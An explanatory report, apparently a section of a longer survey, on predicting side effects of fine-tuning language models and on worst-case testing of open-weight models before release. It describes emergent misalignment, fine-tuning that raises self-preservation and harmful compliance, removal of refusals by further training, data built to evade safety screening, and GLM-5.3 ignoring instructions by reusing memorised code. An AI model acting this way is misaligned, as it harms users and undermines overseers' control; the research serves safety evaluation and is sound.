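If a request for insecure code prevents the broad misalignment, as the teaching control suggests, a trainer could add such a request to the training data on purpose. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. The trainer begins the training examples with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the prompt out when the model is in use.

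They first tried it on mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 to do both. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks and the unpopular tastes. Emergent misalignment fell substantially in all three cases, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

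The formula for a training step suggests that the added prompt protects the model by making a bad answer more likely from the start. The gap between the model's answer and the target is then smaller, so there is less pressure to change its behaviour everywhere. Tan and colleagues propose much the same mechanism. A similar-looking prompt that didn't describe the bad behaviour had no protective effect, which is consistent with this explanation.

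The method therefore depends on finding a prompt that brings out the trait before training. A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, reports that prompts which elicit the trait more strongly also suppress it better afterwards. A trainer can measure how strongly each candidate prompt elicits the trait and choose among many without a full training run. But a model with good safety training may refuse to show the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to elicit either bad advice or broader misalignment. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and the best told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

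The trainer also has to know which trait to inoculate against. This is possible for emergent misalignment, which is now well known, but not for a side effect nobody has thought of.

Even when inoculation works, some prompts may still bring out misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still cause broad misalignment, although that sentence had not appeared in training and mentions only insecure code. They couldn't explain why. People who download a fine-tuned model can write their own system prompts, so a model that behaves well under its maker's prompt may behave differently under theirs.

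## Forecasting a fine-tune before it is run

Inoculation prompting protects only against side effects that the trainer can name in advance. Trainers would rather be able to predict the side effects from the model and dataset before the training run. In 2026 several groups tested how well this works. The accuracy of these forecasts depends heavily on what the forecaster already knows.

### Spillover across 24 traits

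Hunter and colleagues tried to predict spillover, a change in behaviour that the fine-tuning data did not target. They studied 24 traits, including power-seeking, sycophancy, cooperation, a taste for risk and a tendency to claim sentience. They induced traits in four ways: a system prompt asking for the trait, eight example answers placed before the question, supervised fine-tuning on 50 such answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. They used all four methods on Qwen3.5-9B, but only some of them on its base model and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

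Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 on each trait. The spillover from a trained trait $A$ to another trait $B$ is

$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{logit}}_B(\text{after}) - \overline{\mathrm{logit}}_B(\text{before})}{\sigma_B}, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the score as a fraction, the bar means an average over test prompts, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the logits for trait $B$. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95 to 99 counts for more than a rise from 50 to 54. If training for $A$ moved every score for $B$ from 20 to 40, the average logit would rise by about 1, and with a $\sigma_B$ of 2 the spillover would be about 0.5.

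Hunter and colleagues then compared ways of predicting the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. They scored the forecasts with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a forecast puts all the effects in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than random.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Prompting the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
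| Average spillover from fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

Forecasts from fine-tuning other models account for about half of the variation in ranks, measured by the squared correlation. Forecasts from prompting account for about a third, and Claude's forecasts for about an eighth. Claude could read the trait definitions, test questions and scoring rules, but not the results. Hunter and colleagues also gave Claude various theories of fine-tuning to reason from, including the persona selection model, but none clearly improved its forecasts.

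The best forecast on the list requires having already run the same training on another model. Prompting takes only one sentence and no training. Putting example answers in the prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning another model when the target was the Qwen base model (0.67), but it was almost useless for the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B (0.16).

Some of the side effects would have been hard to guess. Supervised training for cooperation made all three models more compliant with requests to harm, sabotage or retaliate against particular people or groups, raising harmful compliance by an average of 0.84. The same training also made the models more punitive, by 0.62. Training a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation score by 1.10, and training it in virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56.

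With supervised fine-tuning, developers can't reliably find such links by training a model to be harmful and noting which harmless traits rise with it. The correlation between the effect of $B$ on $A$ and the effect of $A$ on $B$ was only 0.18, compared with 0.56 for reinforcement learning.

Side effects were usually smaller than the intended effect, with a median ratio of about a quarter. But Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so some of what they couldn't predict may be chance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that chance matters, reporting that only 2 of 12 open-weight models trained on insecure code became misaligned consistently across repeated runs with different random seeds. The training answers also never show one trait in isolation. An answer written to be cooperative may also be deferential or blunt, and the model can learn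 that too.

### Drift towards the base model

One forecast in the table ignores the trained trait and uses the average change in trait $B$ over all the other fine-tuning runs on the same model. It does as well as prompting for the trained trait. Much of what fine-tuning does to a model's character therefore seems to depend on the model and little on the trained trait.

Hunter and colleagues call this average change drift. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B on average claimed sentience more readily (by 0.72), helped with harmful requests more readily (0.56) and showed less care for the user (−0.99). When they trained it on data meant to teach no particular trait, it changed in the same directions but by smaller amounts (0.15, 0.15 and −0.34).

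This fits the idea that a fine-tuned model moves back towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, Qwen3.5-9B's drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between its base model and itself. A general pull towards the middle of the scale would produce some of this correlation, but it was still 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues allowed for that. For the neutral datasets it was 0.43.

The source of the training answers also matters. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers written by other models. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, the changes in Llama's traits closely matched the differences between the two models (a correlation of 0.90). The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.38 for Nemotron, the latter no better than chance. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's answers to improve its mathematics may therefore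 also give it some of the stronger model's character. Unlike subliminal learning, this doesn't seem to require a shared starting model, perhaps because the author's character is visible in ordinary prose.

### One line for many models

Mukherjee and colleagues found much more regularity by asking a narrower question. If a model has learned to give unsafe medical advice, for example, how often will it give unsafe advice about home repairs? They trained models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in a single subject, then measured how often each one showed the same fault in that subject and in others.

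Percentages are awkward to compare directly because they can't go below 0 or above 100. The probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$, removes these limits. It takes a percentage and gives the point on a standard normal curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. After this transform, the results lay close to a straight line:

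$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is how often the fault appears in the training subject, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is how often it appears in another subject. The intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ differ between pairs of subjects. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would become infinite, so Mukherjee and colleagues first added 0.5 to the count of faulty answers and 1 to the total.

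When all layers were updated, a single line fitted all five models for each pair of subjects, across learning rates from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$. The $R^2$, the share of the variation the line accounts for, was at least 0.9 for 14 pairs. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Settings that reduced the fault in other subjects generally did so by making the model learn less in the training subject.

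Changing which layers are trained does change the line. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. To see what this means, take an invented intercept of −0.5 for both. If 90% of medical answers are unsafe, $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is 1.28. The steeper line gives 0.63 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.31, which converts back to 62% unsafe answers about home repairs. The flatter line gives 0.37 × 1.28 − 0.5 = −0.03, or 49%. Other starting rates give:

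| Unsafe medical answers | Home repairs, slope 0.63 | Home repairs, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% | 64% |

If the intercepts are equal, the flatter slope helps only when more than half the medical answers are unsafe. Mukherjee and colleagues can't explain why training late layers limits the spread. Adding a direction to the activations induced unsafe advice most effectively in the middle layers, and the slope did not fall steadily from early to late layers.

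The high $R^2$ values also overstate how well the method forecasts, because each line was fitted to data that included the models it describes. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to all but one model and used it to predict the one left out, the median $R^2$ was still 0.94 for sycophancy but fell to 0.67 for unsafe advice. The clearest exception was OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. A line fitted to the other four would have overestimated how quickly unsafe medical advice increases in OLMo.

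### How much, and which

Mukherjee and colleagues' nearly straight line is compatible with Hunter and colleagues' conclusion that spillover is hard to predict, because the two groups measured different things. Mukherjee and colleagues chose a fault, trained it in, and measured how much of the same fault appeared elsewhere. Hunter and colleagues asked which of 23 other traits would change, and in which direction. A researcher can predict how much a chosen fault will spread without being able to predict which other traits will change.

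The two sets of results overlap a little. Hunter and colleagues found that runs with a stronger effect on the target trait also had larger side effects, with a correlation of 0.45. Mukherjee and colleagues used learning rates ranging from far too low to teach the model anything to very high, and a straight line fits more easily when the points are so widely spread.

Predicting how much a fine-tuned model will misbehave may not reveal what kind of misbehaviour to expect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, reports that two fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

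To use the line, a trainer needs results from earlier fine-tunes on the same pair of subjects and the new model's rate in the training subject. Before training, the trainer can only guess that rate, so the line is mostly useful for avoiding tests in the other subject. A forecast made before training has to start from the original model, the training data, or both.

### Persona vectors and value representations

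A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. It starts with a set of prompts, each with one answer that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. The model reads all the answers, and the vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations:

$$v_\ell = \overline{h}_\ell(\text{trait}) - \overline{h}_\ell(\text{opposite})$$

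The researcher keeps the layer where adding the vector changes the model's behaviour most. This requires no fine-tuning, but the researcher needs access to the activations and has to name the trait first.

Such directions probably matter in fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early in pretraining still steer the finished model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions, present before fine-tuning, that carries broad misalignment. Removing those directions from the activations throughout training on bad data cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

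A direction that can cause a behaviour doesn't by itself tell a trainer which training will strengthen it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested whether persona vectors and similar tools can predict this. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They then trained four open-weight base models on 49 of the values, one value at a time, and measured the effect on the others in 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. If $a$ is how well the model follows a value before training and $a'$ how well it does afterwards, the effect is

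$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a} \;\text{ if } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a'-a}{a} \;\text{ otherwise}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap and gives 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

The forecast for two values is the cosine similarity of their vectors. Across all pairs, the best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of 0.05, so two values that sound alike are hardly more likely than others to rise together. No method of this kind could have scored above 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training for honesty may affect caution more than training for caution affects honesty.

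These forecasts don't require the training data. Liu and colleagues generated their example answers from the base model, and better examples didn't help much. But the forecaster needs to know which value the training will teach, and real datasets seldom teach exactly one. The vectors also seem to carry over between models. Tables of the similarities between values had an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods, so a forecaster may not need to start over for each new model.

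### Forecasts from the training data

Sometimes the trainer has a dataset but doesn't know what it teaches. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to find out without training. They run the untrained model on the dataset, record its activations at the last token of each example, and average them at every layer. They then ask the model test questions while adding the average, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, to its activations:

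$$\tilde{a}_\ell = a_\ell + \alpha\,\overline{h}_\ell$$

If a model answering in this state names pandas as its favourite animal more often than usual, the forecast is that training on the data would have the same effect.

They tested this on datasets built to pass on a preference although the text appeared unrelated to it. Searching for keywords and asking GPT-4o to read the data both failed to detect anything. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

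| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close, one got the direction right but missed nearly all of the effect, and one got the direction wrong. The choice of $\alpha$ makes these figures harder to interpret. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In their safety tests, where they list the result for each value, the reported forecast is the highest rate they found. An $\alpha$ of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so if they used that rule throughout, the forecast could never be lower than the original model's rate, and the method could not have predicted a fall such as the one for New York City.

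In those safety tests, the method correctly predicted that training on instructions with no safety content would make the model less safe, but it overestimated the effect. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the forecast was 52.1%. For the panda data, the method took about 450 seconds, compared with 2,519 for the fine-tune. It requires the data, access to the model's activations and a question that would reveal the side effect, so it would miss the preference for pandas if nobody thought to ask about them.

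Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, forecast without activations by having a language model read the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and tested for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. This forecaster predicts whether a given dataset will increase a given failure in a given model more than harmless training would. They kept the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so both were new to the forecaster.

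They measured accuracy by AUROC, which is the probability that the forecaster ranks a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared above one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Chen, Lee and colleagues reached 0.80 by breaking the question into four numbers:

- how often that failure had appeared in earlier fine-tunes
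- how coherently the data push towards that failure
- how strongly the data push towards any failure at all
- how often the model already shows the failure before training

A simple formula, fitted to earlier results, turns these numbers into a probability. It judges the data almost entirely by the third number, so whether a dataset pushes hard in some bad direction matters more than whether that direction matches the failure being forecast. We would expect this if bad data bring out a generally bad character.

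With an AUROC of 0.80, the forecaster is useful but far from reliable. It was right 69.7% of the time on a test set where half the cases were failures. Chen, Lee and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a popular dataset that had passed OpenAI's filter, the resulting models did better on the multiple-choice questions in most cases. In longer simulated conversations, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples. Someone must also specify which failures the forecaster should consider.

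Training data can also be designed to pass safety screening and still misalign a model, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. They extend the first-order formula for a single training step. If $\phi$ measures the behaviour and $\ell_m$ is the loss on example $m$, the influence of giving that example slightly more weight is

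$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\,\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m$$

The new part is $H$, the table of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset rises as the weights move away from their trained values. With a single weight, suppose $\nabla\phi$ is 2 and $\nabla\ell_m$ is −3. If $H$ is 4, the influence is 6/4 = 1.5. If the loss rises ten times as sharply, $H$ is 40 and the influence is only 0.15.

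A large model has too many weights for anyone to compute $H$ exactly, so Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used approximations. They trained OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then scored every example for influence and trained again without a fifth of them. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

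The scores mattered more when the training set was small. Training on the most influential tenth of the data gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. Paulo and colleagues couldn't say what made an example influential. Influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by score.

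The method needs a model that has already become misaligned, along with prompts that bring out the misbehaviour, so it is not really a forecast. A trainer can use it to clean a dataset before a second attempt. Scores from one model might serve as a forecast for another, but they transfer only partly. When the same model was run twice with different seeds, the scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education.

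### What an open-weight developer lacks

The developer of an open-weight model has the original weights, and usually the base model too, but not the data that someone will later use to fine-tune it. This is a serious handicap because Chen, Lee and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or the kind of failure. Of their four numbers, the only one that comes from the target model alone is how often that model already shows the failure. By itself, it had an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

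Forecasting with persona vectors or prompting requires only the user's aim, but the developer doesn't know that either. It can guess common aims, such as giving medical advice or writing code, and test them. Cooperation would have seemed a safe aim to most people, so the developer would have to test aims that seem harmless as well as suspicious ones.

Drift is the most useful thing a developer can measure without knowing anything about the user. The developer can fine-tune copies of the model on several unrelated datasets and see which traits change every time, or compare the model with its base model to see what fine-tuning might undo. These tests would give users some warning of what to expect from ordinary training, but Hunter and colleagues showed a clear drift towards the base model only for Qwen3.5-9B.

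The people who fine-tune the model are better placed to forecast the result because they have the weights, the data and a purpose, which is all most of these methods need. But a clinic that trains a model on patient letters has little reason to suspect that the letters could affect how the model answers a request for help with revenge, so it may never test for this.

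## Testing before release for what derivatives could do

A developer can't count on the people who fine-tune its model to check for side effects, and some of them will want the model to be dangerous. So before releasing the weights, the developer has to evaluate both the model it built and the models other people could make from it.

Developers have often estimated a model's potential for harm by reporting how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how misleading this can be. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

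Suppose $C(\Phi)$ measures the ability of a model with weights $\Phi$ in some dangerous field. Testing the released model measures $C(\Phi_0)$, but the developer needs to know

$$C^*(B) = \max_{\Delta\Phi \,\in\, R(B)} C(\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi)$$

where $R(B)$ is the set of all changes to the weights that somebody with resources $B$ could make. The resources include money, computing power, data and skill. A worst-case evaluation tries to estimate $C^*(B)$ by first making the model as dangerous as possible and then measuring what it can do.

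### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran such an evaluation on gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker themselves, training the model with OpenAI's most effective in-house methods. Some of the training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. The rest aimed to make it as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

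OpenAI's safety policy tracks a third danger, AI that can improve itself. Wallace and colleagues left this out because the model was far from a worrying level of this ability and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

The policy calls a model's ability "High" when it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High in both fields. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

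In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, although some of the training had targeted this skill. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with web browsing.

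In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early.

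According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that attackers could not fine-tune the model to reach High, even with OpenAI's own training tools. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

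### Why the result is a lower bound

OpenAI's researchers could try only some of the changes that an attacker might make. If $T$ is the set of changes they tried, then

$$\max_{\Delta\Phi \,\in\, T} C(\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi) \;\le\; C^*(B), \qquad T \subset R(B)$$

A high score would have proved that someone could make gpt-oss dangerous, but a low score doesn't rule this out, because a better method may lie outside $T$.

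Wallace and colleagues list several ways their tests may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small and lacked some material, such as real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had improved results by having a model split a task among several copies of itself. They also didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

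An attacker can also spend more computation after training, by making more attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 6% in 12 attempts and 84% in 367. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded group might manage that many when searching published code for flaws, but that the risk of detection would deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

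The bound is still informative for a while. In 2025 few attackers could have trained a model as well as OpenAI could, and a group that could do much better might not have needed gpt-oss. But the weights stay available while data and tools improve and computation gets cheaper. The set $R(B)$ for a given sum of money therefore keeps growing after release, and the developer can't withdraw the model when an old test result is no longer reassuring.

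Probably few developers publish worst-case evaluations, though there doesn't seem to be a public count. Wallace and colleagues found little earlier work to build on, and in 2026 Casper and colleagues still list testing tampered models among the field's open problems. Outside evaluators don't necessarily run worst-case evaluations either. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models in July 2026, it made no special effort to draw out their full ability, and said its results were therefore probably slight underestimates.

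### GLM-5.3 and the same base model

One of the two models in AISI's evaluation was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its later history gives some idea of how large such an underestimate can be. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026 and announced its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two share a base model and "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pretraining.

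Z.ai's card includes these scores:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known security flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turning a given flaw into a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Attack tasks solved, out of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | Attack tasks solved, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% |
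| HLE with tools | Difficult academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% |

GLM-5.3 was only modestly better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, but its score for exploiting them more than doubled on ExploitBench and more than tripled on ExploitGym. Z.ai describes how it ran these tests on GLM-5.3 but not how GLM-5.2 was tested, so different tools or settings could account for part of the gap. Japan's AI Safety Institute also put GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

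Evaluators who tested GLM-5.2 in July could not have predicted this from its scores. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. AISI reached the same conclusion on short tasks. In AISI's test on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill needed at that point or the ability to plan over a long task.

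Both assessments may have been right about GLM-5.2 as released, but neither measured how capable the same base model could become with further training, which determines how dangerous its derivatives could be.

### How a small improvement becomes a large one

An attack usually has several stages, and a failure at any of them can end it. If there are $n$ stages and the model gets through each independently with probability $q$, it completes the attack with probability $q^n$. With ten stages, raising $q$ from 87% to 94% more than doubles the share of attacks completed, from about 25% to about 54%.

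These numbers are invented, and ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. But the example may help explain why Z.ai saw the largest gains in the later stages of exploitation. It also suggests that a score of zero for completed attacks, like the one gpt-oss got in simulated networks, is weak evidence of safety. If an attack has ten stages, a model that succeeds at each one half the time would complete about one in 1,000 attacks, and a model that succeeds 80% of the time would complete about 107 in 1,000.

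A release test should therefore record how far each attempt gets. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does this for ExploitBench, giving the number of tasks in which each model reached each milestone towards a working attack. Readers can then see whether a model fails at every stage or keeps failing at one, a weakness that further training might fix.

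Testers who train a model only in the dangerous field may also miss abilities that depend on general skill. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of gpt-oss's hacking failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, and their extra cyber training did little to fix these. GLM-5.3 improved at long tasks and ordinary programming as well as at hacking. If testers had trained GLM-5.2 only on hacking puzzles to estimate the worst case, they might have found a much smaller gain than GLM-5.3 showed. Someone who later trained the model to program better, for innocent reasons, might also have made it better at hacking.

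It isn't clear how much of GLM-5.3's jump came about this way. Z.ai lists the gain under "Emergent Cyber Capability" and says the ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up training. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai also trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. So Z.ai probably expected an improvement but underestimated its size, even though it had the weights and ran the training itself.

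An outside group might not have got as far in two months. Z.ai already had the training system and people who knew the model, and it may have spent more on GLM-5.3 than most attackers could afford. The jump shows that one well-equipped team could make changes of this size. To find out what a cheaper effort could do, someone would have to train the released GLM-5.2 with an attacker's budget.

### The two-week delay

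Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 without publishing its weights because it considered the model's hacking ability serious. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company planned about two weeks of further security checks and work on safeguards. In the meantime, it restricted the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no restrictions on use.

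A delay like this can give the developer time to discover that it shouldn't release the model, and give defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tool. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. But two weeks is a short time for the owners of the affected software to fix the flaws and get users to install the updates.

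The delay helps much less with safeguards, because once the weights were released, people could remove anything Z.ai had added to the model in those two weeks. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release, and modified copies are now circulating.

Anthropic, by contrast, did not release the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. It gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a head start that lasted about five months, until attackers could get models with similar abilities, such as GLM-5.3.

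### Assessments after release

Several organisations tested GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who published their own assessment on 29 September. They found that the model was good at building complete attacks on its own.

In October the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In these attacks it moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

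Anthropic's and Irregular's tests both suggest that GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent misuse.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open release as reckless. This is a reason to be cautious about its judgement that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what attackers can do, and about its comparison with its own Claude models, whose safeguards it found to hold. Its findings about GLM-5.3's abilities are easier to trust because CAISI, Irregular and Z.ai itself reported similar results.

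Some test scores may instead overstate practical skill. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which could help it spot what had changed. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no correct version to compare with. The model repeatedly output memorised code even when the researchers explicitly told it not to. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so the problem affects comparisons between models as well as individual scores.

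A worst-case evaluation has two sources of error. The testers may fail to find the training that would raise the score most, which makes the result too low. The test may also measure something other than the dangerous ability, which can make the result too high. More training effort reduces the first error but not the second. To reduce the second, the testers need problems that the model can't have seen.

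### What a release adds

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs more than an estimate of $C^*(B)$, even a perfect one. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues argued that the important quantity is marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that from closed models, web searches and other existing tools, and that the comparison should include existing defences. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

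OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss concerned marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues gave this kind of comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights. A commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems.

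How much a release adds to what attackers can do depends largely on which existing tools it is compared with. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, which was 22.2 points above Kimi K3, another Chinese model, whose weights its developer had promised for the end of July, but well below the 78.0% of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. The release added a lot compared with Kimi K3, but nothing for people who can get Fable 5 to attack software for them. A closed model's ability should therefore count in the comparison only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards.

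OpenAI's choice of o3 as the comparison for gpt-oss raises the same issue. OpenAI used a version without refusals to represent what an attacker might extract from the public o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. If attackers could extract less than that, the comparison made gpt-oss look less risky than it was.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but didn't do the same to the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those. Treating all the models alike would be fairer but wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because each score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the difference between two lower bounds can be too large or too small. For example, a new model might score 50 after such training and the best existing one 45. If their true maximums are 70 and 46, the release adds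 24 points instead of 5. If they are 55 and 60, it adds nothing.

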